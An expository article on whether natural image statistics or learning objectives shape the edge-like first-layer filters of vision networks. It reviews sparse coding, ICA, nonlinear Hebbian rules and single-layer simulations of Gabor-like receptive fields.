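# Do image statistics or training objectives determine the early filters of vision networks?

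## Filters, image statistics and the question

A convolutional neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new values from the output of the layer before. The first layer applies filters, which are small arrays of weights, directly to the pixels. Training adjusts these weights together with all the others in the network. Networks trained on ordinary photographs usually develop similar-looking first-layer filters. Some are small striped squares that respond to edges at a particular angle, and others are blobs or stripes of contrasting colour. Researchers often cite these shapes as evidence about what a network has learned.

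Early filters may carry little information about the task a network was trained on. A current textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), repeats a common view when it describes such filters as appearing "regardless of what the network was trained to do". If so, their shapes may come from the photographs. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, found something similar in models of the visual cortex, where input statistics and preprocessing constrain the shapes strongly and the details of the learning rule only modestly. Testing this idea on trained networks requires some vocabulary and a decision about what the images are supposed to predict.

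### What a first-layer filter is

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first layer has 96 filters. Each covers a square of 11 × 11 pixels in three colour channels, and so has 363 weights. To compute a filter's response at one place in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter to the next place and repeats the calculation.

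The Sobel kernel, a hand-designed edge detector, is a small example of a filter. Its three rows of weights are (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). On a uniform patch the weights cancel and the response is 0. On a patch with two black columns (value 0) and a white column (value 1) on the right, the response is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the white strip runs along the bottom instead, the response is 0 again. The kernel therefore detects vertical edges but not horizontal ones.

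A first-layer filter has one weight for every pixel value it covers, so it can be viewed as an image. The usual display shows a weight of zero as mid-grey, positive weights as lighter and negative weights as darker; for colour filters, the three channels of weights are shown as red, green and blue. The picture is also the pattern that produces the filter's largest response among all patches of equal overall contrast. Filters in deeper layers can't be pictured this simply because their inputs are the outputs of other filters. Chowers and Weiss (2022) point out in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* that the first layer is easier to study than the rest because its output is a linear function of the image.

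Displayed this way, many of AlexNet's filters are grey gratings, with a few light and dark stripes at various angles and widths that often fade towards the border of the square. Others are smooth blobs or broad stripes in opposed colours, such as green against pink or blue against orange.

### Patches and their statistics

A patch is a small square cut from an image, the size a filter covers. A greyscale patch of 12 × 12 pixels is a list of 144 numbers, or a point in a 144-dimensional space. A large collection of patches forms a cloud of points, and the input statistics describe the shape of this cloud.

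Covariance measures how two pixels vary together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, with a correlation of around 0.9, and the similarity fades slowly with distance. Chowers and Weiss found a correlation above 0.5 between pixels ten apart. Suppose a patch has only two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. If each pixel's value is plotted on its own axis, the cloud of patches is a long thin ellipse along the diagonal where both pixels are equal.

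The principal components are the axes of that ellipse, in order of variance. For the two-pixel patch, they are the sum of the pixels, with variance 1.9, and their difference, with variance 0.1 (after scaling both axes to unit length). In larger patches, the covariance of two pixels depends almost entirely on their separation, so the principal components are approximately sinusoids, which are regular waves of light and dark that fill the whole patch. The broad waves (low spatial frequencies) have the most variance.

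Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation. In the two-pixel example this shrinks the sum by a factor of 1.38 and enlarges the difference by a factor of 3.2, which turns the ellipse into a circle. On a photograph it weakens slow changes of brightness and strengthens fine detail. A circle looks the same after any rotation, so there are many ways to whiten the same data, and the choice among them affects filter shapes considerably.

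Variances and covariances are second-order statistics, and they do not capture edges. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) explain that a sharp edge is a sum of sinusoids of many frequencies whose phases line up at the edge. Pairwise correlations determine the strength of each sinusoid but contain no information about the phases. Olshausen and Field illustrate this with a picture of squiggly lines. The lines disappeared when they synthesized a new picture to match the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, but came back when they matched the joint statistics of whole 3 × 3 blocks, although each block covers a much smaller area.

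Kurtosis is a simple measure of such higher-order structure. It is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, and excess kurtosis is the amount above 3. Suppose a filter gives a response of 0 to nine patches in ten, and +1 or −1 equally often to the rest. The variance and the average fourth power are both 0.1, so the kurtosis is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 and the excess is 7. A high value means that the filter barely responds to most patches and responds strongly to a few, as an edge detector does on a photograph with few edges.

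Gabor filters are the standard mathematical description of the striped squares in AlexNet. A Gabor filter is a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian window. Across the stripes, its weights follow exp(−x²/2σ²) · cos(2πx/λ), where λ is the width of one light-dark cycle and σ is the width of the window. With λ = 6 pixels and σ = 2 pixels, the weight is 1 at the centre, −0.32 three pixels away and 0.01 six pixels away. The filter is then a light bar between two fainter dark bars, with almost nothing beyond them. With a much wider window, the filter becomes a plain sinusoid, like a principal component.

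### Oriented filters without labels

Gabor-like filters were known before AlexNet, both from recordings of neurons in the primary visual cortex and from computer models trained without labels. Olshausen and Field obtained them in the 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They required a weighted sum of learned patterns to reproduce each image patch, with most of the weights close to zero. For each patch, the algorithm first found the weights that minimized the reconstruction error plus a penalty on nonzero weights. It then changed the patterns slightly to lower the same total. The training images were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, preprocessed with a filter that roughly whitened them and removed the finest detail.

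The 192 patterns of 16 × 16 pixels started out random. After about 400,000 presentations, they were mostly localized and oriented, with a range of sizes, and the kurtosis of the weights had risen from 7.0 to 20. Principal components of natural patches instead filled the whole patch, and Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from noise that had the same strength at each frequency as the natural patches but random phases. Three different formulas for the activity penalty gave qualitatively similar results. This is slight evidence that the exact objective is unimportant, though all three formulas reward sparseness and so differ much less than reconstructing an image and classifying it.

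Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, found similar filter shapes with independent component analysis (ICA). They cut 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four scenes of trees, leaves and the like, whitened them fully, and then used ICA to learn 144 filters whose outputs were as statistically independent as possible. Most of the filters were localized and oriented.

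The ICA filters remove all correlations between outputs, but so do principal components scaled to equal variance and the filters from a symmetric form of whitening, which are tiny spots with a contrasting surround, each centred on one pixel. These three sets are related by rotations of the whitened data, so second-order statistics cannot distinguish them. Higher-order statistics can, since the average excess kurtosis of the outputs was 10.04 for ICA, 4.5 for the spots and 3.74 for the principal components.

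The two studies differed in some details. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were mostly thin, fine-scale edge detectors, while Olshausen and Field's patterns came in many sizes. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their own algorithm on Olshausen's preprocessed images, it also produced patterns of many sizes, and they attributed part of the original difference to preprocessing. Olshausen's images also came from different photographs, so the test does not isolate the effect of preprocessing, but it does show that the learning principle did not explain the whole difference.

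More recently, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, compared AlexNet's filters with ICA filters from patches of ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which AlexNet was trained. AlexNet's filters look similar to the ICA filters but not to the principal components of the same patches. In three convolutional networks, they also found that the excess kurtosis of the first-layer responses rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, just when AlexNet's Gabor filters appeared. The parallel is striking because AlexNet was trained to classify labeled images, while ICA uses no labels. It does not settle the cause, because the photographs, the architecture and the optimizer could each have contributed.

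### Five possible causes

Input statistics are the regularities in the training images, ignoring their labels. Preprocessing is any fixed transformation of the images before learning, such as whitening, blurring or colour conversion. Both are settled before training starts, and someone with the prepared images could measure their combined effect without knowing anything about the network. The hypothesis that images determine the filters means that input statistics and preprocessing together determine them.

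The training objective is the quantity that learning minimizes or maximizes. In contrastive learning, a network receives altered copies of each image and learns to produce similar outputs for copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, give a case where the objective clearly matters. They trained a network with a single convolutional layer of 256 filters. When the alterations were simple, such as a shifted crop, each filter became a sinusoid spanning its full 11 × 11 area. A stronger mixture of flips, crops of random size and shape, and colour changes produced much more localized filters. The alterations define which images the network should treat as the same, so they belong to the objective. But they also change the pixels that reach the first layer, so the experiment does not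 perfectly isolate the objective's effect.

Architecture covers the size and number of the filters, the nonlinearity after them and the arrangement of the later layers. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels is too small to contain several stripes, whatever the images contain. Later layers can also affect which filters a network learns. The network used by Torralba and Weiss averages each filter's output over the entire image. It learned sinusoids even from centred photographs of faces, where the statistics differ considerably between positions. They attribute this to the averaging, which discards position.

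The optimizer is the procedure that changes the weights, including its starting point, step size and stopping time. It matters whenever several sets of filters meet the objective equally well. Torralba and Weiss used an objective with many equally good solutions and found that the dynamics of gradient descent influenced which one the network reached.

### Three levels of prediction

"The images determine the filters" can mean at least three things, of increasing strictness, and the evidence for them differs.

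Level 1 concerns how sensitive the whole filter set is to each spatial frequency. Chowers and Weiss measure this with an energy profile, the root-mean-square response of the filters to each principal component of the patches. For K filters w₁, …, w_K and a principal component u_i, the profile e_i is given by

e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_k · u_i)².

In the two-pixel example, a pair of filters that each copy one pixel has the same value, 0.71, for the sum and the difference. A single filter with weights (1, −1) has 0 for the sum and 1.41 for the difference. To predict level 1 from images and preprocessing alone, one would compute the covariance of the prepared patches and write down the profile, up to an overall scale, before training any network. A correct profile does not determine the filters' shapes. Bell and Sejnowski's scaled principal components, spots and ICA filters look clearly different,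 but they have practically the same energy profile because rotating a filter set leaves the profile unchanged.

Level 2 is whether the filters are localized and oriented, which is what people usually mean when they call edge detectors universal. If images and preprocessing alone determined this, we could use them to predict whether Gabor-like filters will appear, and the prediction would hold for any reasonable task and network. The contrastive sinusoids are one difficulty for this view because they are oriented but not localized. Another possible exception comes from *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which compares four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. None of the rules produced clearly oriented filters; the first layers showed patches of opposed colours instead. A score for how selective each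 filter is for one frequency averaged 1.99 after standard training by backpropagation and 1.73 for untrained random filters, a gap well within the spread between filters. The most likely explanation is that training barely changed the first layer, in which case the photographs had little opportunity to shape its filters.

Level 3 is the exact mix: how many filters of each size, orientation and colour a network learns. Some of this may well follow from the images. Removing the correlations between the colour channels of natural photographs gives approximately one grey channel, one red-green channel and one blue-yellow channel, and when Torralba and Weiss trained on colour images with simple alterations, each sinusoid used just one of the three. The number of filters of each kind is harder to derive from the images. Bell and Sejnowski explain their surplus of fine-scale filters by noting that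 small filters cover less area, so more of them are needed to tile a 12 × 12 patch. That number depends on the size of the patch as well as on the scenes. If images and preprocessing alone determined level 3, every objective, architecture and optimizer would produce the same mix. Two networks trained on the same prepared images would refute this if their mixes clearly differed by more than a change of random starting weights produces.

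## Nonlinear Hebbian learning and what it predicts

Predicting filters from prepared images requires knowing how a learning rule turns image statistics into weights. Brito and Gerstner work this out for Hebbian rules, in which each weight changes according to its own input and the unit's response. These rules are named after Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. Several well-known models of the visual cortex are versions of one such rule, and for a single unit they differ only in one function of one variable. The question is then how much this function affects the filter.

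### The learning rule

A unit with filter w receives a patch x and computes the weighted sum u = w·x. Its response is y = g(u), where g is the unit's response curve. In a linear unit, g(u) = u. In a neuron, g is the firing rate as a function of the input current, and the rate stays at zero until the current reaches a threshold.

After each patch, the weights change by

Δw = η x h(y),

where η is a small step size and h, the plasticity function, determines how the change depends on the response. If h(y) is positive, the filter becomes more like the patch. If it is negative, the filter becomes less like it. Substituting y = g(w·x) gives

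Δw = η x h(g(w·x)) = η x f(w·x).

The effective nonlinearity f applies g and then h. Only f appears in the final rule, so a linear unit with plasticity function y² learns the same filter as a unit with response curve u² and linear plasticity.

The weights would often grow without limit under this rule, so simulations usually divide w by its length after each step. Suppose a whitened patch has two pixels, w = (1, 0), η = 0.01 and f(u) = u³. The patch (2, 1) gives u = 2 and a change of (0.16, 0.08), which turns the filter by about 4 degrees. The patch (0.5, 1) gives u = 0.5 and turns it by only 0.07 degrees. With a cubic f, learning depends mostly on the few patches that already drive the unit strongly.

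### What the rule maximizes

Let F(u) = ∫₀ᵘ f(v) dv. By the chain rule, the gradient of F(w·x) with respect to w is x f(w·x), which is the direction of the weight change. Each step is therefore a step of gradient ascent on F(w·x) for the current patch. Over many patches with a small step size, the rule performs gradient ascent on the mean of F(w·x) over all patches, written ⟨F(w·x)⟩.

Statisticians call this kind of search projection pursuit. It looks for a direction along which the projected data have an unusual distribution. Blais, Intrator and colleagues (1998) give the usual motivation in *Receptive Field Formation in Natural Scene Environments*. Most projections of a high-dimensional cloud of points are approximately Gaussian, so any interesting structure probably lies in directions where the projection is not Gaussian.

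This makes it possible to predict a filter without simulating learning. The predicted filter is the candidate with the highest average value of F over its responses to the patches. The images affect the prediction only through the distribution of responses, and the learning rule affects it only through F.

In the linear case f(u) = u, F is u²/2, and its average is half the variance of the responses (for patches with zero mean). On the correlated two-pixel patches from the previous section, the rule therefore learns the first principal component, which is the sum of the pixels. After whitening, the variance is 1 in every direction, so the average of F is 0.5 for every filter of length 1. No filter is then better than any other, and the weights perform a random walk, as Savin, Joshi and Triesch (2010) point out in *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*. On whitened data, a preference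 for edge detectors therefore requires both a nonlinear f and higher-order statistics.

### Earlier models as special cases

Sparse coding looks least like a Hebbian rule because its objective is to reconstruct the image. With a single unit, the quantity to minimize is

E = ½|x − wy|² + λS(y),

where S is the penalty on activity, λ is its weight, y cannot be negative and w has length 1. If the penalty is simply S(y) = y, the best response to a patch is y = (w·x − λ)₊, where the subscript means that negative values become zero. With λ = 3, a weighted sum of 2 gives no response and a weighted sum of 5 gives a response of 2.

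The algorithm then holds y fixed and changes w to lower E, which gives Δw ∝ xy − wy². The second term points along w, so it changes only the filter's length, which the rescaling restores. The remaining term is x(w·x − λ)₊, a nonlinear Hebbian rule in which f is a linear rectifier with threshold λ. One can check this by substituting the best response into E, which gives ½|x|² − ½(w·x − λ)₊². The first term does not depend on the filter and the second is −F, so minimizing the average of E is the same as maximizing the average of F. Other penalties give other response curves. For example, a fixed penalty for any nonzero response gives a curve that is zero below a threshold and jumps to u above it.

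ICA reaches the same form in the opposite way, with a linear response and a nonlinear plasticity function. In *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja derive a rule that finds one component by maximizing kurtosis. On whitened data with w of length 1, the variance of u is fixed, so maximizing kurtosis means maximizing ⟨u⁴⟩, which corresponds to f(u) = u³. Their argument assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent hidden signals with unit variance. The response is then a weighted sum of those signals, with weights z₁, z₂, … whose squares add up to 1, and its excess kurtosis is Σ zⱼ⁴κⱼ, where κⱼ is the excess kurtosis of signal j. Mixing signals makes the response more Gaussian, so kurtosis is highest when the response contains only one signal. For example, if two signals each have κ = 3, an equal mixture has an excess kurtosis of 1.5, while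 either signal alone has 3.

The Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro (BCM) rule of 1982 models how synapses (the connections between neurons) change with experience. Its plasticity function is h(y) = y(y − m), so responses below the threshold m weaken the active synapses and responses above it strengthen them. The threshold follows the average squared response, m = ⟨y²⟩, so it rises when the unit becomes too active, which stabilizes the weights without rescaling. Brito and Gerstner treat m as constant, arguing that it adapts faster than the weights but slowly enough to average over many patches. With a sigmoid response curve σ, the effective nonlinearity is σ(u)(σ(u) − m).

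Triplet spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a more detailed model, fitted to experiments on the visual cortex. In this model, strengthening a synapse depends on one spike (a brief electrical pulse) from the input neuron and two from the receiving neuron, while weakening it depends on one spike from each. Averaged over time, this gives h(y) = y² − by. Brito and Gerstner combined it with the response curve of a realistic neuron model, which is approximately g(u) = a(u − θ)₊ with a = 143 Hz per nanoampere and θ = 0.08 nanoamperes. With b = 22.1 Hz, an input current of 0.15 nanoamperes makes the neuron fire at 10 Hz and weakens the active synapses, while a current of 0.30 nanoamperes makes it fire at 31 Hz and strengthens them. Weakening changes to strengthening at θ + b/a, or about 0.23 nanoamperes.

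| Model | Response g(u) | Plasticity h(y) | Effective nonlinearity f(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, penalty λy | (u − λ)₊ | y | (u − λ)₊ |
| ICA by maximum kurtosis | u | y³ | u³ |
| ICA by maximum information | u | −tanh y | −tanh u |
| BCM | σ(u) | y(y − m) | σ(u)(σ(u) − m) |
| Triplet spike timing | a(u − θ)₊ | y² − by | a²(u − θ)₊(u − θ − b/a) |

Bell and Sejnowski used ICA by maximum information, but their algorithm learns all its filters together, whereas the entry describes only a single unit.

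### Several units

Identical units that learn independently all climb the same function, so nothing stops them from learning the same filter. In sparse coding, the shared reconstruction prevents this. Unit j tries to explain only the part of the patch that the other units have left over, which is the residual

x̃ⱼ = x − Σ_{k≠j} wₖyₖ.

Unit j responds to the residual x̃ⱼ with g(wⱼ·x̃ⱼ), and its weights change in proportion to x̃ⱼ g(wⱼ·x̃ⱼ). This is the one-unit rule applied to the residual instead of the original input. If one unit already reconstructs a vertical edge well, little of that edge remains in the residual, so learning favors a different feature for a second unit.

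Using the residual is also equivalent to having the units inhibit each other. Unit k lowers the input to unit j by wⱼ·wₖ times unit k's response, so units with similar filters suppress each other most. In their simulations, Brito and Gerstner replaced these fixed strengths with inhibitory connections that grow until the responses are uncorrelated, and updated each filter using the whole patch instead of the residual. They acknowledge that the second simplification has no theoretical justification, but report that it made no qualitative difference to the filters.

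For ICA, Hyvärinen and Oja find filters one at a time on whitened data, forcing each new filter to be at right angles to all earlier ones. This stricter method limits the number of filters to the number of dimensions, whereas sparse coding has no such limit.

The images and F determine the best filter for a single unit. When many units compete, the data each one learns from also depend on the other units' filters, so the mix of sizes and orientations depends on the number of units and how they compete as well. The average of F still shows which filters would be best for a unit on its own, and in Brito and Gerstner's simulations on whitened patches, the filters of larger networks spread out around that optimum. The theory therefore predicts level 2 (localized and oriented shapes) more directly than level 3 (the exact mix).

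### The selectivity index

Whether a given f leads to edge detectors depends on how it ranks different distributions of responses. On whitened patches all filters of length 1 have responses with the same variance, but localized oriented filters have heavier tails than the rest. Brito and Gerstner therefore compare two standard distributions, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak and has an excess kurtosis of 3, represents the responses of an edge detector. The Gaussian represents those of a filter without any particular structure. The selectivity index is

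SI = (⟨F(l)⟩ − ⟨F(g)⟩) / σ_F,

where l is the Laplace variable, g here is the Gaussian variable and σ_F is a positive factor that puts different functions on a common scale. If the index is positive, learning favours heavy tails. If it is negative, learning favours responses that are as close to Gaussian as possible.

For the linear rectifier f(u) = (u − θ)₊, F is half the squared excess over the threshold θ. The mean squared excess is ½exp(−√2 θ) for the Laplace variable and (1 + θ²)Q(θ) − θφ(θ) for the Gaussian, where φ is the Gaussian density and Q(θ) is the probability of a value above θ.

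| Threshold θ | Laplace | Gaussian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.075 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.0058 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 0.0072 | 0.0002 | 35 |

At θ = 0, the squared excess is the squared response for positive values. Its average is half the variance for any symmetric distribution, so there is no preference. A higher threshold leaves only the tail, where the Laplace variable has much more probability than the Gaussian. Below zero, the preference reverses. At θ = −1, the average is 1.88 for the Laplace and 1.92 for the Gaussian, so the index is negative.

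Heavy-tailed variables also have more values near zero than a Gaussian with the same variance. At unit variance, a Laplace variable lies within 0.5 of zero 51% of the time, compared with 38% for a Gaussian. This explains how functions as different as u³ and −tanh u can favour the same filters. The function u³ favours filters with rare large responses. The integral of −tanh u is −log cosh u, which is highest at zero and falls only about linearly far from it, so −tanh u mainly favours filters with many responses near zero.

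Some functions have a positive index only for certain settings. A rectified power uᵖ has one only if p is above 1. A sigmoid has a negative index when centred on zero, but a positive one when its centre is more than about 1.2 from zero. The triplet model's nonlinearity, with its lower threshold at 1, has a positive index only if its upper threshold is below about 3.5. If the upper threshold is too high, most of the tail weakens the synapses instead of strengthening them.

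The index shows that a function favours heavy tails, but it contains no information about images. Finding which filters produce those tails requires measurements on photographs.

### Functions that fail

Reversing the sign of f also reverses the signs of F and the selectivity index, so if f favours heavy tails, −f favours the most Gaussian responses available. On whitened photographs, Brito and Gerstner found that all seven functions that produce localized oriented filters produce random-looking patterns when their signs are reversed. This makes sense because a filter with random weights combines many unrelated details of a patch, so its response is fairly close to Gaussian. Many different random filters do this about equally well, so no regular shape stands out.

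Every function with a positive index therefore has a counterpart with a negative one, and in this sense about half of all functions fail. The result goes back to Hyvärinen and Oja (1998), who showed in *Independent component analysis by general nonlinear Hebbian-like learning rules* that any f divides the possible distributions of a hidden signal into two halves. The rule finds signals from one half when the learning term has a plus sign and from the other half when it has a minus sign. It fails only for distributions exactly on the boundary. The proof requires whitened data and weights of constant length.

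Symmetric functions, for which f(u) = f(−u), are a separate exception. Take f(u) = u², so that F(u) = u³/3. A response of 2 contributes 8/3 to the average and a response of −2 contributes −8/3. If each patch were exactly as common as its negative, in which light and dark are exchanged, these contributions would cancel. The average would then be zero for every filter, and learning could not increase it. Photographs have this symmetry only approximately. Brito and Gerstner tried −cos u and (|u| − 2)₊, and both produced filters that were localized but had no orientation. The selectivity index does not predict this outcome, since it is zero for every symmetric function.

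Rectification avoids the problem by setting negative responses to zero, so they no longer cancel positive ones. With f(u) = u² for positive u and 0 otherwise, the index is positive. Blais and colleagues use rectification for every rule based on odd powers of the response, including a quadratic form of the BCM rule.

### What "robust to the nonlinearity" means

About half of all functions fail to produce edge detectors, so robustness means only that most of f's details do not matter once its sign is right. Brito and Gerstner conclude that learning from whitened photographs generally has only two possible outcomes, a localized edge detector or a random pattern without localization. A function with the wrong sign does not produce another regular shape, such as a grating across the whole patch.

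The agreement between sparse coding, ICA and BCM is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because all three favor non-Gaussian responses. Sparse coding rewards heavy-tailed activity by design, and ICA finds non-Gaussian signals. The models' agreement shows that the exact way of rewarding non-Gaussian responses is unimportant, but not that an objective with a different purpose would have the same effect.

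Even among functions with a positive index, the choice can matter in principle. The earlier example of a filter that responds to only one patch in ten, with +1 or −1, has a kurtosis of 10, compared with 6 for a Laplace variable. Scaled to unit variance, its nonzero responses are ±3.16. A rule with f(u) = u³ ranks this filter above one with Laplace responses. A rectifier with threshold 3 ranks it below, because the filter's positive response exceeds the threshold by only 0.16, so its mean squared excess is 0.0013, against 0.0072 for Laplace. With threshold 2, the filter again ranks above the Laplace one (0.068 against 0.030).

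The choice of the nonlinear function f matters less if the data are a mixture of independent signals. The 1998 analysis by Hyvärinen and Oja shows that each signal with a suitable distribution is then a local optimum for practically any f, although different functions may rank the signals differently. Photographs are not exact mixtures of this kind, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same filters for every f. The robustness of edge detectors to the choice of f is an empirical result, based on simulations and on measurements in which five functions all ranked the same localized oriented filter above four other patterns.

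### Correlated inputs

Most of this reasoning assumes whitened patches. On correlated data, the average of F depends on the variance of the responses as well as the shape of their distribution, and the variance can easily dominate. Brito and Gerstner (2016) treat the stabilizing terms in different models as details that rescale the filter without changing its shape. Brito and Gerstner (2024) revise this view in *Learning what matters*, because on correlated inputs some ways of stabilizing the weights change what the unit learns.

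The difference is easiest to see for purely Gaussian data, which have no higher-order structure to find. With a linear unit and f(u) = u³, the average weight change ⟨xy³⟩ is then exactly 3⟨y²⟩⟨xy⟩. This points in the same direction as ⟨xy⟩, the change under a linear rule, so a unit with weights of fixed length learns the first principal component. Suppose that the rule instead contains a second, weakening term:

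Δw ∝ xy³ − (⟨y⁴⟩/⟨y²⟩) xy.

For Gaussian data, the ratio in brackets is 3⟨y²⟩, and the two terms cancel on average. Pairwise correlations alone therefore cause no systematic learning, however strong they are.

This second rule increases ⟨(y/σ)⁴⟩, where σ is the root-mean-square response. Dividing by σ removes the effect of variance, so the objective has the same value as on whitened data. The optimal unit also responds to each photograph the same way with or without prior whitening, although its weights on the raw pixels look different because they include the whitening. The BCM rule works similarly, with a lower power of y. Its threshold is ⟨y²⟩ rather than the exact ratio, but Brito and Gerstner (2024) show that the two are equal once the length of the weights has settled.

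The invariance is exact only if the unit is linear or a rectifier with its threshold at zero, the strengthening term is a pure power of the response, and the inputs have zero mean. The sigmoid of the original BCM model breaks it, and so does a strengthening term with a threshold. In a test with 60 inputs, 20 shared a sparse signal and another 20 shared a stronger Gaussian signal. An invariant rule learned the sparse signal, while a rule with the same strengthening term but a weakening term proportional to the weights learned the Gaussian signal.

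The influence of preprocessing therefore depends on the learning rule. Whitening can determine whether rules that only fix the length of the weights learn edge detectors or principal components, but it should make little difference for rules that normalize the response. Blais and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 1998, when objectives that divided by a power of the variance gave more consistent filters across two kinds of preprocessing than objectives that subtracted such a power.

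### Reaching the optimum

Even when the optimum hardly depends on f, learning can be slow to reach it, and there may be several optima. *Tensor decomposition of higher-order correlations by nonlinear Hebbian plasticity* (Ocker and Buice, 2021) analyses rules of the form f(u) = uᵃ. A filter w stays unchanged under such a rule if the average change ⟨x(w·x)ᵃ⟩ points along w. For a = 1, these filters are the principal components, and learning almost always ends at the first component. For higher powers, several of the unchanged filters can attract the weights, and the starting weights determine which one the unit learns.

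Ocker and Buice prove this for data whose higher-order correlations split into features at right angles to each other. Suppose there are two such features, with strengths 3 and 1, and a = 3. Weights that start within 60 degrees of the stronger feature's axis end there, and all others end at the weaker feature. If a = 5 instead, the limit falls to 53 degrees. On whitened patches of photographs with a = 2, most runs ended at the strongest feature, but a noticeable share did not. The choice of f can therefore affect how often a unit learns each filter even when the set of possible filters stays the same.

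Learning takes longer when a unit has more inputs. Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, studies a single unit with f(u) = (u − 2)₊ whose N whitened inputs contain K sparse features. In high dimensions, random starting weights are nearly at right angles to every feature. Their overlap with the closest feature is about √(2 log K / N), or 0.21 for a greyscale patch of 16 × 16 pixels with as many features as pixels. For symmetric features, the average gradient shrinks as the cube of this overlap while its random fluctuations stay about the same size, so learning time grows as N³/(log K)² even with the best possible step size. For asymmetric features it grows as N²/log K, and Brito's simulations confirm this second formula.

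If K equals N, enlarging a patch from 12 × 12 to 24 × 24 pixels would increase the learning time about 39-fold for symmetric features and 13-fold for asymmetric ones. Brito suggests that this could help explain why convolutional networks benefit from small filters. It also means that a first layer may lack clear edge detectors only because it didn't train for long enough.

Savin and colleagues report a case in which a reasonable nonlinearity failed in practice. Their spiking neuron adjusts its response curve during learning to keep its activity sparse, and it learned single bars from images of several overlapping bars. When they froze the curve in its final state and started again with new weights, the neuron didn't learn a bar, even in much longer runs. They consider that it may have fired too rarely at the start. If so, the neuron failed to reach the optimum, and the result isn't evidence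 that the optimum had disappeared.

Brito points out that units in networks trained on labels also start from a weighted sum w·x, but he leaves open whether his analysis extends to learning with target values. In backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks, the weight change for a first-layer filter is the patch multiplied by an error signal from the later layers. This signal depends on the label and on the responses of all the other units. Two patches with the same value of w·x but different labels can therefore push the filter in opposite directions, which no function f of w·x alone can reproduce.

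## Simulations in single-layer models of vision

Under nonlinear Hebbian learning, a unit should learn the filter with the highest average of F over the training patches. Brito and Gerstner (2016) used simulations to study which filter that is for photographs, and whether many competing units learn filters close to it. They took a million 16 × 16 pixel patches from the photographs that Olshausen and Field had used for sparse coding. They rotated patches by 90 degrees at random, which made horizontal and vertical edges equally common, and then fully whitened them.

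### Comparing filters without training

Brito and Gerstner compared five fixed filters without any learning, by computing the average of F over each filter's responses. The first had random weights. The next two were waves that filled the patch, one fine and one broad. The fourth was the difference of two Gaussian blobs, which is localized but has no orientation. The fifth was a Gabor filter with a light-dark cycle of 5 pixels, under a window with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels across the stripes and 2 pixels along them.

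They repeated this for five effective nonlinearities: a linear rectifier with threshold 3, a quadratic rectifier like that of the triplet model, the negative sigmoid from ICA, and two functions that follow from other sparse coding penalties. The Gabor filter had the highest value for all of them, and the relative values of the other patterns were also similar across the five.

The scores for each function run from 0 for its worst pattern to 1 for its best, so they show the ranking but not how large the advantage is. For the function derived from the penalty log(1 + y²), the selectivity index is positive but small at every setting. The blob was also much wider than the Gabor filter, so the comparison does not separate the effects of orientation and size.

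### What single units learn

Training from random weights avoids this problem, because the unit can reach any filter. Brito and Gerstner ran four trials for each of ten functions. The five functions from the comparison all led to localized oriented filters, as did u³ and −sin u. The linear function and the two symmetric ones did not, for the reasons given in the previous section. −sin u succeeded even though it switches repeatedly between strengthening and weakening as u grows, because most responses to whitened patches lie between −π and π. In that range it has the same sign as −tanh u and similarly favours responses near zero. For a single unit trained on whitened photographs, level 2 (localized and oriented shapes) therefore holds across a wide range of functions.

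Brito and Gerstner computed the average of F for Gabor filters of different sizes but fixed proportions. A width of about 3 to 4 pixels was best for all five functions. A filter of width 4 has a light-dark cycle of 4 pixels and a window with a standard deviation of 1.2 pixels across the stripes and 2.4 along them. A pixel grid cannot represent cycles shorter than 2 pixels, so the best filters are close to the finest detail the image can contain. This fits the fine scale of Bell and Sejnowski's ICA filters, which also came from fully whitened patches.

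The filter's position affected the value only near the border of the patch, where the value fell. All five functions favoured horizontal and vertical filters. In 50 separate runs with a single unit, most of the learned filters had one of these two orientations, at random positions. This preference may come from the photographs, because turning patches by 90 degrees balances horizontal against vertical edges but does not make diagonal edges more common. It may also come partly from the square pixel grid, which represents thin diagonal stripes differently from upright ones.

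### Networks of 50 and 1,000 units

When Brito and Gerstner simulated several units, they added the inhibitory connections described earlier. Gabor functions fit the learned filters well, and they excluded fewer than 5% of the filters because of a poor fit.

In a network of 50 units, the filters spread over different positions, and some became diagonal. In a network of 1,000 units, about four times the number of pixels in a patch, the filters covered the full range of positions and orientations and varied more in length and width. They still clustered around the shapes that are best for a single unit, as the theory predicts.

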